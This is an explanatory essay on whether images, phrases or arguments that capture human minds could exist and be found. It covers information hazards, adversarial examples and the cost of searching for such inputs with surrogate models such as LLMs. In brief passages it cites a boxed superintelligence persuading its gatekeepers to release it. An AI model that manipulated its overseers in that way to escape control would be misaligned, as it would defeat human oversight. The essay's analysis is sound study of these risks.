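# Mind-Capturing and Self-Replicating Ideas: Possible in Principle, Feasible in Practice?

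## What are mind-capturing and self-replicating ideas, and what does "feasible" add to "possible"?

In science fiction, a basilisk is an image, text or sound that harms anyone who takes it in. The name comes from a mythical creature whose glance kills. The British writer David Langford gave the idea a computer-age form in his short story "BLIT", published in *Interzone* in 1988. A laboratory technique in the story produces pictures that the human brain cannot process, and whoever sees one dies. To use one as a weapon, terrorists need only a stencil, spray paint and distorting goggles to protect themselves.

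The reasoning behind the story came from logic. Langford told Liptak in *Author Spotlight*, an interview for the magazine *Lightspeed*, that he had been reading *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Douglas Hofstadter's popular book on mathematics and minds. Gödel's theorem shows that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains true statements that the system cannot prove. Hofstadter compares the theorem's effect on mathematics to that of a record whose vibrations destroy the record player. Langford wondered whether a picture could do the same to human vision. His undated essay *What if ... the human brain could be hacked into?* describes such a picture as a Trojan horse that crashes the brain's pattern recognition, and ends with his hope that no such picture is possible.

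A mind-capturing input is an image, sound, argument or idea that reliably makes a person act or believe against their own considered judgement. A self-replicating idea is one that leads those who adopt it to pass it on. Either is possible if at least one input with the effect exists, whether or not anyone could find it. Feasibility also requires that a given attacker could find the input, deliver it and, if need be, spread it with the resources and time available. People easily move from believing that such an input is possible to believing that it is feasible. The heroine of Ken MacLeod's novel *The Cassini Division* complains about this, because her society keeps wasting effort on Langford's invention out of worry that "if someone could think of it, somehow it could be done".

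### Harmful information, true and otherwise

Outside fiction, the usual vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Information Hazards* (2011) defined an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". His first examples are of information that enables harm, such as the genome of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a hydrogen bomb. Reading it doesn't injure the reader, but someone could use it to make the pathogen or the bomb.

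Hazards that harm the knower directly are only part of the catalogue. Convergence Analysis, a research group, noted in 2020 that this part has no settled name ("knowledge hazards" is one candidate) and that people often mistake it for the whole. In a lecture the same year, Anders Sandberg, a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford, distinguished information that is inherently dangerous to know from information that hurts only by spoiling some state of mind, as a plot summary does, and from information that lets somebody cause harm in the world. Liu and Writer summarise the lecture in the script of an educational video and describe inherently dangerous information as relatively rare in life and common in stories.

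Among Bostrom's types, the neuropsychological hazard comes closest to Langford's picture. It is information that does damage because of the particular way human brains are built, and that would not harm a more idealised mind. His real-world example is photosensitive epilepsy, in which flickering light or certain geometric patterns can set off seizures. In 1997 a Japanese cartoon with a strobing explosion sent 685 children to hospital by ambulance, though nobody reported lasting harm. This is good evidence that a moving image can override a nervous system, but poor evidence for capture, because the seizure serves no further purpose for the sender.

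Other types work through thought and desire:

- An ideological hazard arises when an idea combines badly with what a person already believes. Bostrom imagines a man, Bob, who is committed to doing whatever a certain scripture commands and has not yet learned that it commands him to drink sea water.
- A temptation hazard works on weak self-control, as when a recovering alcoholic reads a vivid description of a fine wine.
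- A biasing hazard sets off a known error of reasoning. People who had just watched a wheel of fortune stop at a high number gave higher estimates of how many countries Africa has.
- A role model hazard works by imitation. Bostrom's example is the wave of suicides that followed Goethe's novel about young Werther.

Bostrom also says that the form of a message can matter apart from its content, since a vivid account can provoke reactions that a dry one would not. He calls this risk an evocation hazard.

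The alcoholic's case meets half of the definition of a mind-capturing input, because the person acts against their own better judgement. But the effect isn't reliable. The same description makes most readers thirsty at worst, and even the alcoholic sometimes stops reading. Bob's case is reliable, but only for Bob, and only because he already deferred to the scripture over his own judgement.

Bostrom deliberately restricts his definition to true information, because the harm that falsehoods do is obvious enough. But an idea that captures someone may be false, like a fraudulent prophet's promises, and some mind-capturing inputs, such as a flicker or Langford's fractals, are neither true nor false. His definition excludes both kinds, and it mostly covers information that captures nobody, such as trade secrets, troop positions and the score of last night's match.

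### Persuading, capturing, replicating

An idea can affect a person in three different ways, and people often mistake evidence of one for evidence of another.

Persuading someone means changing what they believe or do through their own judgement. A doctor who talks a patient into taking a tablet has persuaded them, even if the patient never mentions it to anyone. Capturing someone means making such a change against their judgement. The border between the two is blurry, but Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems do what people intend), proposed a useful test in 2016. Something went wrong if the listener, given a complete account of how the argument worked on them, would no longer think they should have been persuaded. An ordinary lie also fails this test, but it stops working when the listener checks it, and few lies work on everyone. Christiano was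 unsure what to say about an argument that passed every such review and was still wrong, or whether to call it a vulnerability at all.

Killing someone does not capture their mind either, because a dead person can't carry out anyone's commands. Fiction has closer examples, and SF Encyclopedia's *Basilisks* entry, which Langford wrote, lists many of them. The aliens in A. E. van Vogt's *The War Against the Rull* draw simple patterns of lines that implant hypnotic commands in anyone who looks at them. The film at the centre of David Foster Wallace's *Infinite Jest* absorbs its viewers so completely that they want nothing else.

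An idea can replicate without persuading or capturing anyone. People pass on jokes because they enjoy telling them, and nobody has to believe them. Bostrom recalls that his grandfather, after watching a football match live, could never help hinting at the result to Bostrom's father, who was waiting to see the recording. The hints passed on the result without changing anyone's mind. The idea of Langford's basilisk has also spread. Greg Egan, MacLeod and Charles Stross all used it in their own fiction, and MacLeod's heroine calls it a "viral meme in its own right", one that copies itself down the centuries without needing to work. The name also spread to philosophy through Roko's basilisk, a 2010 thought experiment that one web forum banned. But the picture in the story does not replicate, because its victims die before they can show it to anyone, and a living terrorist has to paint each new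 copy.

An idea that both captures minds and replicates would resemble the virus in Neal Stephenson's novel *Snow Crash*, which crashes the brain through the eyes and also spreads between people. This combination worries people most and is the hardest for an attacker to achieve. Evidence of one property, such as a joke heard by a hundred million people (replication) or a seizure in one viewer (capture), is not evidence of the other.

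### What an attack needs

For an attacker who wants to reach many people through a single input, five things have to hold in turn:

1. An input with the desired effect exists.
2. Someone finds it.
3. The attacker gets it in front of the target, for as long as it needs.
4. It works on more than one person.
5. Those whom it affects pass it on, in a form that still works.

Langford assumes the first four links in his story and does without the fifth. Real attackers can skip links too. Someone who wants to control one particular official can stop after the third, and someone who owns a television network hardly needs the fifth.

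Each link matters only if the ones before it hold, so the probability of the whole is a product:

P(attack) = P(exists) × P(found, if it exists) × P(delivered, if found) × P(works on others, if delivered) × P(spreads, if it works on others)

Someone who is certain that a capturing input exists, but gives each of the four remaining links a one-in-ten chance, should put the whole attack at one in ten thousand. These figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. The formula is easy to misuse because the links are not independent. A searcher able to find such an input probably understands people well enough to deliver it, so later links deserve higher odds once the earlier ones hold. Bostrom mentions an extreme case of this, in which a superintelligent machine that can only exchange text with its human gatekeepers persuades them to release it. Still, the calculation shows that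 an attack can be very unlikely even if a capturing input certainly exists.

Three quantities help in judging the links. Prevalence is the share of all possible inputs that have the effect. If there are N possible images of a given size and K of them capture a given person, the prevalence for that person is K/N, and the existence claim is only that K is at least 1. Search effort is the trials, computation and time needed to find an input that works. Required exposure is the time, attention and contact needed for a known input to take effect on one person. This is a glance for Langford's picture, but for Bob's scripture it includes the years it took to make him a believer.

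How rare bad inputs are determines how hard they are to find only if the attacker guesses at random. If one input in a million is bad, random guessing takes about a million tries on average. But few attackers guess at random. While proposing a way to make AI systems harder to attack, Christiano argued that the difficulty of finding a bad input is a more meaningful measure than the chance that a random input is bad. If finding one is exponentially hard, nobody will meet one in practice. The flashing screen shows that a bad input can also be rare but easy to find. Hardly any of the possible sequences of video frames flash at the right rate to trigger a seizure, but anyone who has heard of photosensitive epilepsy can make one in minutes.

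Prevalence still matters for accidental discoveries. The makers of the 1997 cartoon were not trying to cause seizures but drew a sequence that did, so such sequences cannot be very rare among the things animators naturally draw. People have made a great many pictures, and nobody has stumbled on one that kills every viewer. This is evidence that such pictures are rare among the ones people make, but much weaker evidence that a deliberate search would not find one.

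How much searching an attacker must do also depends on what other people have already found. Bostrom writes that an adversary faces "a vast search task" in working out which of countless ways of doing harm will work best, and that merely drawing attention to a promising one shortens the task. Once somebody publishes a working input, the next attacker has to do almost no searching.

### A key that nobody can guess

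The key to an encrypted file certainly exists, but no one can find it by guessing. A 128-bit key is a string of 128 ones and zeros that locks and unlocks the file. There are 2^128 such strings, about 3.4 × 10^38. We know one of them opens the file because the owner's computer chose it.

*CSC 580*, a handout for a university cryptography course, calculates how long it would take to guess a 128-bit key. The hypothetical machine has a million custom chips, each testing a billion keys a second, or about 2^50 keys a second in all. An attacker would need to try half of the 2^128 keys on average, which would take this machine nearly five million billion years. The universe is about 14 billion years old. If fifteen more years of steady progress in computing made the machine a thousand times faster, the search would still take nearly five thousand billion years.

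Such verdicts hold only for a given state of technology. Trying every key of the Data Encryption Standard, an older American cipher with 56-bit keys, was always possible, but according to NIST, the US standards institute, it became practical only after the cipher had been a government standard for about 20 years. The handout's machine would try every key in 64 seconds.

Better methods can matter more than faster machines. The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) replaced the older cipher, and Ars Technica's *Contrary to popular superstition, AES 128 is just fine* (2026) describes its 128-bit version as the most widely used. Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, calculated in April 2026 that breaking this version with a quantum computer, as many people expect to happen, would take about 4.3 × 10^23 times as much computation as breaking a 256-bit elliptic-curve key. A sufficiently large quantum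 computer might break the elliptic-curve key in minutes, even though that key is one of roughly 2^256 possibilities, compared with 2^128 for AES-128. This is because the elliptic-curve key has mathematical structure that a quantum algorithm can exploit, whereas the best known quantum attack on AES-128 is still a kind of search through the keys. The comparison illustrates Christiano's point that a rarer target can be much easier to find.

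How far the comparison applies to minds depends largely on feedback. A key with one wrong digit fails as completely as a key with every digit wrong, so a failed guess gives no hint of where to look next. People do give hints, by frowning, hesitating or half agreeing, and a searcher who can use them may need far fewer trials than the prevalence suggests.

The key is known to its owner, but some things can be proved to exist even though nobody knows what they are. A hash function turns a text of any length into a fingerprint of fixed length. Since there are more texts than fingerprints, at least two texts must share one, so there is also a very short program that prints those two texts almost instantly. Yet cryptographers rely on hash functions for which nobody can produce such a pair. As Rogaway (2006) wrote in *Formalizing Human Ignorance*, the efficient attack always exists, and "it's just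 that us humans might be unable to write it down".

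## Why think that an input able to capture a mind exists at all?

Some texts must share a fingerprint, because there are more texts than fingerprints, but nobody has a similar proof that mind-capturing inputs exist. People who believe in them argue from a story about record players, the amount of information that enters the eye, or the mistakes of artificial neural networks. These arguments mostly support weaker conclusions than people draw from them.

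### A record for every record player

Langford's inspiration was *Contracrostipunctus*, a comic dialogue in Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. A Crab buys a record player and believes the salesman's claim that it can reproduce any sound. His friend the Tortoise brings him a record titled "I Cannot Be Played on Record Player 1". After a few notes, the machine shakes itself to pieces. The Crab buys a more expensive machine, and the Tortoise destroys it with a new record.

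The argument has four steps:

1. A perfect record player can reproduce every sound.
2. A record player is a physical object, and some sound would make it vibrate until it broke.
3. Someone can put that sound on a record.
4. If the player reproduces the sound, it breaks. If it can't reproduce the sound, it was never perfect.

It follows that no record player is perfect, but some may still be unbreakable, as the Tortoise's visitor Achilles notices. A low-fidelity player survives because it cannot produce the sound that would destroy it. The Tortoise answers that such a player defeats the Crab's purpose of owning a perfect one. But human vision was never perfect in this sense. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) points out that people feel they see a whole scene in sharp colour, although their resolution drops drastically a few degrees away from the centre of gaze. A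 brain might survive a dangerous picture by failing to take it in, much as the low-fidelity player survives the record by failing to reproduce its sound.

The second step is harder to justify. Hofstadter can stipulate that some sound breaks each machine because he is writing a story, but the argument has to show that some picture would break a brain. Gödel's theorem doesn't show this. It concerns what formal systems can prove, and reading unprovable sentences doesn't harm mathematicians.

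Even if every brain did have its record, making one would take detailed knowledge of that brain. The Tortoise asks the shop for the make of the machine, writes to the manufacturer for a description of the design, and analyses the whole construction before he composes the music. When the Crab changes machines, he has to start again. Nobody can get such a description of a particular person. The Tortoise's records also only break the machines, which is closer to killing someone than to capturing their mind.

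The Crab's last record player, Omega, is his own invention. Before playing a record, it scans the record with a camera, calculates what the sounds would do, and if necessary rebuilds itself into a form they cannot harm. Hofstadter doesn't reveal in this dialogue what happened next, though the Tortoise hints that Gödel's theorem is bad news for the Crab. An attacker's obvious target is the part that scans and rebuilds, if that part stays the same from one record to the next. People who learn about a trick and become wary of it resemble Omega. They are harder to fool with the old trick, but an attacker can study how they become wary.

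### One input for each mind, or one input for all

The Tortoise can make a record for every player, but he has no record that breaks every player. Logicians would say that these claims differ in the order of their quantifiers, the words "every" and "some". If C(x, m) means "input x captures mind m", the two claims about minds are:

- For every m there is an x such that C(x, m). Each mind has some input that captures it, possibly a different one each time.
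- There is an x such that, for every m, C(x, m). A single input captures every mind.

If one input could capture everyone, then every person could be captured by some input, but the reverse doesn't follow. If each of eight billion people had their own capturing input and no two people shared one, an attacker would need eight billion different inputs to capture them all. Langford's terrorists use one stencil for a whole city, so they need something much closer to a single input that captures everyone.

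Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, attacked the broadest form of the universal claim, the hope that some moral argument would persuade any mind, including any AI. In *No Universally Compelling Arguments*, Yudkowsky (2008) first argued that even if we consider only minds specifiable in a trillion bits or less, there are about 2^1,000,000,000,000 of them, so a statement about all minds has that many chances to be false.

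Counting alone is a weak reason to reject any particular argument. Most prime numbers are odd, but that's no reason to doubt that 2 is even. Yudkowsky makes a better point by showing how, for any argument, someone could construct a possible mind that rejects it. Suppose a mind contains a transistor that outputs +3 volts when the mind accepts the argument. Someone could build an almost identical mind with a little grey man under a trapdoor, who climbs out at that moment and sets the output to −3 volts. Yudkowsky therefore calls compulsion a property of minds rather than of arguments.

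Defenders of universal arguments can reply that a machine with such a trapdoor isn't really reasoning, or that they only meant every mind *ought* to accept the argument. Neither reply helps an attacker, who needs people to actually give in.

The little grey man example also counts against the weaker claim, that for every mind there is some input that captures it. No input captures a program that prints the number 3 whatever anyone types into it, or a mind with a trapdoor for every possible input. So the weaker claim is false if it covers all possible minds. It could still be true of human beings, but the reasons would have to come from facts about human brains.

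Yudkowsky concedes that some sequence of arguments might compel any neurologically intact human. His example is the one he uses to make people let an AI out of its box, though a footnote says he is joking. Human brains share most of their design, so an input that works on one person is more likely to work on another person than on a mind picked at random from all possible ones. How much more likely depends on the input. Everyone who watched the 1997 cartoon saw the same flashes, but only a small minority went to hospital.

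A large number of possible images doesn't guarantee that one of them can capture a mind, unless each has some chance of doing so. Some people argue that one of them must, because there are so many. Even a picture of 100 by 100 black or white dots has 2^10,000 versions. But there are infinitely many even numbers greater than 2, and none of them is prime.

### Megabits in, ten bits out

The bandwidth argument is an attempt to give the right kind of reason, based on facts about the human nervous system. The eye sends the brain megabits of information every second, while a person's behaviour carries only about ten bits a second, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. An attacker who controls what a person sees can therefore send far more information than it takes to specify what the person does. Light makes neurons fire, firing neurons alter the chemistry of the brain, and any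 change of mind is a physical change of this sort. The argument's conclusion is that some sequence of images would surely make the person do whatever the attacker chose.

Published estimates of the eye's output range from one to 100 megabits a second. Zheng and Meister calculate the upper limit of 100 megabits by multiplying the optic nerve's million fibres by 50 impulses a second per fibre and 2 bits per impulse. *The restless brain*, a paper on the brain's intrinsic activity, puts the flow out of the retina at one megabit a second. It also traces the signal to layer IV of the primary visual cortex, where signals from the eyes arrive.

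| Stage | Zheng and Meister, bits per second | *The restless brain*, bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Information reaching the retina | – | 10,000,000,000 |
| Light-sensitive cone cells of one eye | 1,600,000,000 | – |
| Optic nerve | 100,000,000 or less | 1,000,000 |
| Layer IV of the primary visual cortex | – | 10,000 |
| Conscious awareness | – | 100 or less |
| Behaviour | about 10 | – |

The figure of ten bits a second comes from tasks with a clear measure of success. An expert typist produces 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which puts the typist at about ten bits a second. A champion at solving Rubik's cubes blindfolded inspected a cube for 5.5 seconds before starting. The cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, so he took in 65 bits, or 11.8 a second. Other tasks in Zheng and Meister's survey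 range from about 5 bits a second, for memorising binary digits, to between 30 and 50, for recognising objects, so ten is an order-of-magnitude figure.

The premises are roughly right, but "enough information goes in" doesn't imply "some input produces the behaviour". The amount of information going in limits how much control an attacker could have, but doesn't show that an attacker has any. A street lamp might have a high-resolution camera and switch on when the average brightness falls below some level. The camera takes in millions of bits a second, but an attacker can only use them to turn the lamp on or off, and no image will make it shine red.

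The gap between the figures may even count against the attacker. Zheng and Meister divide a gigabit of sensory input by ten bits of behaviour to get 100 million, which they call the "sifting number" and read as a measure of how much the brain filters out. If they are right, most of what the attacker puts into the image never affects a decision. The attacker's best answer is that some of it must, since people do respond to what they see, and that whoever designs the whole image has some control over which part does.

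### How narrow is the way from seeing to acting?

Sceptics reply that vision affects action mainly through recognition. A person sees that something looks like a snake, a friend or a good dinner, and acts on that. An advertisement for a dinner affects people in much the same way as the dinner would. If images influenced people only through recognition, a picture could do little more to someone than the thing it shows could.

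At the measured rates of 30 to 50 bits a second, half a second of object recognition yields 15 to 25 bits. That is enough to pick one item from a list of between 33,000 and 34 million, but far too few for a detailed set of instructions. A thousand words of English hold about 5,000 bits and take two to three minutes to read at the speeds in Zheng and Meister's survey (28 to 45 bits a second). A picture that installs a complicated plan at a glance would have to do so by some other route.

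A simple command, however, contains very little information. Choosing whether to press a button takes one bit, whatever the button does. A short verse is enough to send Bostrom's Bob, who obeys his scripture, to the sea. A narrow channel therefore limits how elaborate a command can be, but not how much damage a person can do by obeying it.

The attacker might also have a faster route that the ten-bit figure leaves out. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), a paper on brain-computer interfaces, explains that the figure counts only differences that change the outcome of a task. For a typist, it counts which key she presses, but not how hard she presses it or whether she blinks or twitches. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist, called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but said that unconscious processes such as walking could involve much higher rates, according to Case Western Reserve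 University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025).

At least one such route exists, because a flickering screen can cause a seizure without the viewer recognising the flicker as anything. But even a wide channel from the eye to the muscles that keep us upright would not let an attacker choose whom people vote for, though it might let the attacker make them stumble.

Zheng and Meister doubt that unconscious learning takes in much information either. They cite an experiment in which researchers raised kittens among vertical stripes. The kittens saw only edges within about 20 degrees of vertical, a range of 40 degrees instead of the natural 180, and part of their visual cortex reorganised. Even if the brain learned the new range perfectly, it learned only log₂(180/40), or about two bits. That figure is less reassuring than it sounds, because two bits were enough to rewire part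 of a brain. But the researchers controlled the kittens' surroundings as they grew up, which is far more access than a stencil on a wall provides.

### What artificial networks add

The analogy with artificial neural networks starts from the fact that people can already steer them. An adversarial example is an input altered by optimisation so that a classifier or a person misjudges it. In a typical case from the machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein's talk *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*, a small change to a photograph of a bear makes an image classifier take it for a truck. The attacker can freely choose which wrong answer the classifier gives. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that such examples may show that extraordinarily targeted control of neural systems, which include brains, is possible.

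Researchers have observed that neural networks that are good at recognising things have adversarial examples. People often extend this claim to all neural networks, but a network that labels every picture "truck" has none, because its answer never changes. Only experiments can establish whether the pattern extends to brains. Sohl-Dickstein's own experiment, in which subtly altered images biased people's choices by 2 to 3%, suggests that it does to some degree.

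Misjudging a picture is also much less serious than losing control of one's mind. The classifier only outputs a label, so whoever controls the label controls everything it does, whereas a person who mistakes a bear for a truck still has to decide how to act.

Sceptics also argue that most courses of action can have no image that triggers them, because people are at least as programmable as computers and so have vastly more possible courses of action than there are images. This is true of long stretches of behaviour. At ten bits a second, fifty years of waking behaviour come to about ten billion bits, a hundred times what the optic nerve could carry in one second even on the higher estimate. But an attacker rarely wants to control someone for that long. One minute of behaviour is only 600 bits, and images easily outnumber actions that short. Comparing these numbers therefore can neither prove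 nor rule out that an image exists for the action the attacker wants.

Another objection is that an image tuned to one brain might fail on another person, from a different angle, or on the same person in a different mood. Attackers can partly solve this problem by optimising for many conditions at once. *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans* used images made by attacking a set of networks while varying the picture's geometry, and these images still had some effect on people.

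This success also weakens the original intuition, which was that a brain is such an enormous tangle of neurons that there must be a hole in it somewhere. If the same image misleads several different networks and also people, the cause is probably something common to all systems that recognise objects well, rather than a quirk of one tangle. The image may simply look a little more like a cat. Believers can reply that an image which works on everyone has to rely on what everyone shares, so these experiments would miss an image that exploited the quirks of a single brain. That's fair, but such an image wouldn't be a universal input, and each brain would need its own, just as each record player needed its own record.

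### Are data and commands separate in the brain?

Engineers try to keep the data a computer works on separate from the commands that determine what it does with them. Where they succeed, a malicious file can contain false information but can't take over the machine. Some sceptics think the brain has a similar separation. They say advertising and propaganda enter as data, which the brain interprets in its own way and in pursuit of its own goals. To capture a mind, a picture like Langford's would have to act directly on the brain's machinery instead of being processed as a picture.

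Yudkowsky's essay removes one reason to be confident that a barrier keeps inputs from changing a mind's workings. He argues that a mind contains no ghost that reviews its workings and decides whether to go along with them. If an input changes the workings, there is no separate self to object. But such a barrier doesn't require a ghost. A pocket calculator is entirely physical, and no sum entered into it will turn it into a word processor.

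The brain separates inputs from machinery less strictly than the calculator does, because learning consists of inputs changing the machinery, as they did in the kittens. Zheng and Meister propose a division between an "outer" brain that handles fast, rich sensory and motor signals and an "inner" brain that works with the few bits needed to control behaviour. This somewhat resembles the division sceptics have in mind, but it describes a difference in speed and isn't evidence of a security barrier.

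Most supposed cases of an input acting directly on the brain, rather than being processed as data, are ambiguous. Infrasound at around 19 hertz reportedly fills people with dread. That might be a direct effect, but it might equally be an evolved response to the sounds of caves or large predators, in which case the brain is treating the sound as data. Hypnosis resembles a series of commands, but the subject has to understand the words, has usually agreed to follow them, and returns to normal afterwards. Cults change people more than hypnosis does, but they take months and control much of what their members see and hear.

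An input would be clear evidence of a leak if it worked regardless of what it meant to the person and produced an action the sender chose. Flicker meets only the first condition, and advertising only the second. The altered cat pictures come closest to meeting both, if their effect doesn't just come from a faint resemblance to a cat, but they only slightly bias a forced choice between two images.

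A lasting takeover would be harder still, because the brain generates so much of its own activity. *The restless brain* reports that less than 10% of the synapses in layer IV of the primary visual cortex carry incoming visual information, and that the share is similarly small in the relay station that feeds it. This figure counts connections and doesn't measure their strength, but it fits the sceptics' view that a brain tends to drift back to its usual state and that an attacker would need great precision to keep it in any other. However, an attacker who wants a signature or a password needs the effect to last only until the victim has written it down.

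## How much search would it take to find one?

If some input can capture a particular person, the time an attacker needs to find it depends on how many possible inputs there are, what each failed attempt reveals, and whether the attacker can practise on something that responds faster than a person.

### A mind with one bad phrase

Suppose a woman has a vocabulary of 10,000 words, and a single sequence of three words from it, perhaps "teapot seldom nitrogen", makes her obey whoever says it. (Christiano has used a magic phrase of this kind to think about defending AI systems.) An attacker knows that such a phrase exists but not what it is. There are 10,000 × 10,000 × 10,000, or 10^12, possible phrases.

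If the attacker says one new phrase a second, and she shows a reaction only to the right one, the attacker will have to try half of them on average. That takes 5 × 10^11 seconds, or about 16,000 years.

The attacker might instead test inputs on a surrogate model, which is a computer model of a person or brain. If the surrogate reacts to every phrase exactly as the woman would and can process a million phrases a second, the same blind search takes about six days.

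Feedback on partial matches helps even more. Suppose the woman blinks whenever a word is correct for its position. The attacker can keep two words fixed while trying all 10,000 candidates for the third, then do the same for the other two. The attacker needs no surrogate and at most 30,000 trials, which take a little over eight hours at one a second.

| Method | Three-word phrase | Eight-word phrase |
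|---|---|---|
| Blind search on the woman, one phrase a second (average) | 16,000 years | 1.6 × 10^24 years |
| Blind search on the surrogate, a million a second (average) | 6 days | 1.6 × 10^18 years |
| A blink for each correct word, on the woman (at most) | 8.3 hours | 22 hours |
| A blink for each correct word, on the surrogate (at most) | 0.03 seconds | 0.08 seconds |

Even with the surrogate, a blind search for an eight-word phrase would take about a hundred million times the age of the universe. An attacker guided by the blinks can find it in less than a day by talking to the woman. Five extra words make the blind search 10^20 times longer but the guided search less than three times longer. So access and feedback matter far more than the size of the search space.

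Partial feedback still makes the search much shorter than 16,000 years. If the woman blinks only when the first two words are both right, the attacker has to search 10^8 pairs, which takes up to three years at one pair a second. Finding the last word then takes less than three hours.

The example also assumes that only one phrase works. If a million of the 10^12 phrases worked, blind search on the woman would find one in about 12 days on average. But if those million were a random sample of all the possible phrases, someone who hears or reads 30,000 words a day would come across one by accident about once a month. Nobody reports this, so working phrases must be rarer than that in everyday speech. As with Langford's picture, a deliberate search might still find one.

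### Gradients, queries and transfer

People who attack artificial neural networks rarely search blindly, because they often have a copy of the network. They know its parameters, which are the strengths of its connections, and can use them to calculate a gradient. For an image classifier, the gradient is a list of how fast the output changes when each number in the image changes slightly. A small colour image contains about 150,000 numbers. The attacker can calculate the whole list with roughly as much computation as running the classifier a few times, then shift every number slightly in the direction that makes the wrong answer more likely, and repeat.

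An attacker with only query access can submit inputs and see the outputs, but can't see the model's internals. Measuring the same gradient by changing one number at a time would take about 150,000 queries per step. Other methods need fewer queries, but they still need many more runs of the model than an attacker with the parameters does.

Gradients and queries can guide a search only if different wrong answers produce different reactions. If the woman reacts exactly the same way to every wrong phrase, the attacker can't use wrong guesses to get closer to the right one, just as with an encryption key. The attacker's best hope is then to find the phrase by directly examining the machinery that produces her reactions.

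Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* that the usual gradient methods don't work on people, because these need access to the target's internal workings, which nobody has for a brain. They instead used transfer, optimising an input against surrogates and hoping it would also work on the real target. Earlier researchers had found that an image that fools five networks is more likely to fool a sixth. The team therefore optimised each image against ten networks at once, and in their main condition limited the change to 32 steps on a brightness scale of 0 to 255. To make the networks more like people, they added a layer to each that blurred the image away from the centre of gaze, as the eye does. They tested the images on two networks left out of the optimisation, and then on 38 people.

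The participants saw each image for only 63 to 71 milliseconds, which made small effects easier to detect and the comparison with the networks fairer. Signals in these networks travel only from image to answer, whereas the visual cortex has many times more feedback connections than forward ones. A brief flash leaves less time for the feedback to act. The images did influence people's choices, but the surrogates resembled the brain best in the first moments of seeing. An attacker who wants to change what someone does next week needs a surrogate for much more than those first moments.

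Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, judged deep networks "promising—but not yet adequate" models of people, even for recognising objects. They stressed that a network can match people's overall accuracy while making different mistakes. An attacker needs the mistakes to match, because otherwise the images that fool the network won't fool people.

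The alternative is to ask people directly, which is slow and unreliable. Even people who are trying to be consistent give different answers on different days. *Digital twins are funhouse mirrors* (Peng, Brucks and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from an earlier survey which imply that people who answered the same questions twice reproduced their own answers with only about 82% accuracy.

People also remember earlier trials, which affects their answers, whereas a surrogate can start each trial from the same state. The woman in the example listens to 30,000 phrases without getting bored or suspicious, but real people would walk out long before that. An attacker can avoid this problem by trying each phrase on somebody new, but only if the phrase works on many people, which is a stronger assumption than it working on one.

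### The price of a noisy answer

Noise is expensive because the attacker has to average it away. Suppose people read one of two versions of a message and then rate their agreement with it from 0 to 100. Let σ be the standard deviation of the ratings, a measure of how much they vary from person to person, and let δ be the true difference between the two averages. A common rule for planning such an experiment is that each version needs about

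n ≈ 16σ² / δ² people.

The rule follows from the variance of an average, which is σ²/n for n ratings. The difference between two such averages has a variance of 2σ²/n, so its standard error is √(2σ²/n). Experimenters usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm. For this, the real difference δ has to be about 2.8 standard errors. Setting δ equal to 2.8√(2σ²/n) and solving for n gives 15.7σ²/δ², and people round the 15.7 up to 16.

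If the standard deviation is 25 points, an assumed but plausible figure, detecting a 1-point difference between two versions takes 16 × 25² / 1², or 10,000 people per version. Detecting a 5-point difference takes 400 people per version, and detecting a 0.1-point difference takes a million.

Now suppose that each correct word in the magic phrase raises the average rating by one point instead of causing a blink, and that the phrase works on everyone. Each of the same 30,000 combinations of word and position now needs 10,000 people, so the search takes 300 million trials. About 2.5% of the useless words will seem to raise the rating by chance, which is 250 for each position, and the attacker has to test those again. The test also misses the right word a fifth of the time.

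A phrase that really captured people would be much easier to recognise. If it moved the average by 50 points, the formula gives a sample size of only four people per version. An attacker would easily recognise a working input, but would need many more people to detect the weak hints that lead to it.

### Can a language model stand in for people?

A surrogate removes this expense, because the attacker can run it as many times as necessary. But repetition removes only random error. If a surrogate is wrong by nine points about a certain message, the average of a million runs will still be off by about nine points.

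The most obvious surrogates for people's reactions to words are large language models simulating survey respondents. A team led by the Harvard psychology researcher Ashwini Ashokkumar ran a large test of them, published in *Nature* in July 2026 as *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*. The team collected 70 survey experiments with 469 effects and 119,330 American participants, and asked OpenAI's GPT-4 to simulate the responses. The predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones, about as well as pooled human forecasts did. This held even for experiments that were still unpublished when GPT-4's training data ended, so the model wasn't simply recalling the results.

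The predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones, according to taz's *Kann KI das Verhalten von Menschen vorhersagen?*, a German newspaper article on the study. Doubling every effect wouldn't matter much to an attacker, because the best message would still rank first. But the error doesn't always go in the same direction. Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?* describes a trial in which a smaller OpenAI model, GPT-4o-mini, predicted how often people would click on different versions of news headlines, and its predictions recovered only 39% of the real effect. Ashokkumar's team also found lower correlations in a second collection of 15 very large studies.

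Attackers usually care about what people do, and the surrogates have been worse at predicting that. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, used three language models to simulate an experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries had received one of 11 messages or exercises about climate change, or none. The models predicted individual answers almost as well as simple regressions did. But their estimates of the effects of the messages and exercises were off by about nine points on a 100-point scale, roughly twice the regressions' error. The largest errors were in predicting whether people would take action.

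When Li and Ji rewrote messages to argue the opposite side, the predicted attitudes generally moved in the expected direction, but the predicted actions moved in no consistent direction. Part of the reason seems to be that the models' simulations link belief and action too closely. The correlation between believing in climate change and acting on it was 0.11 among real participants and 0.39 in GPT-4o-mini's simulations.

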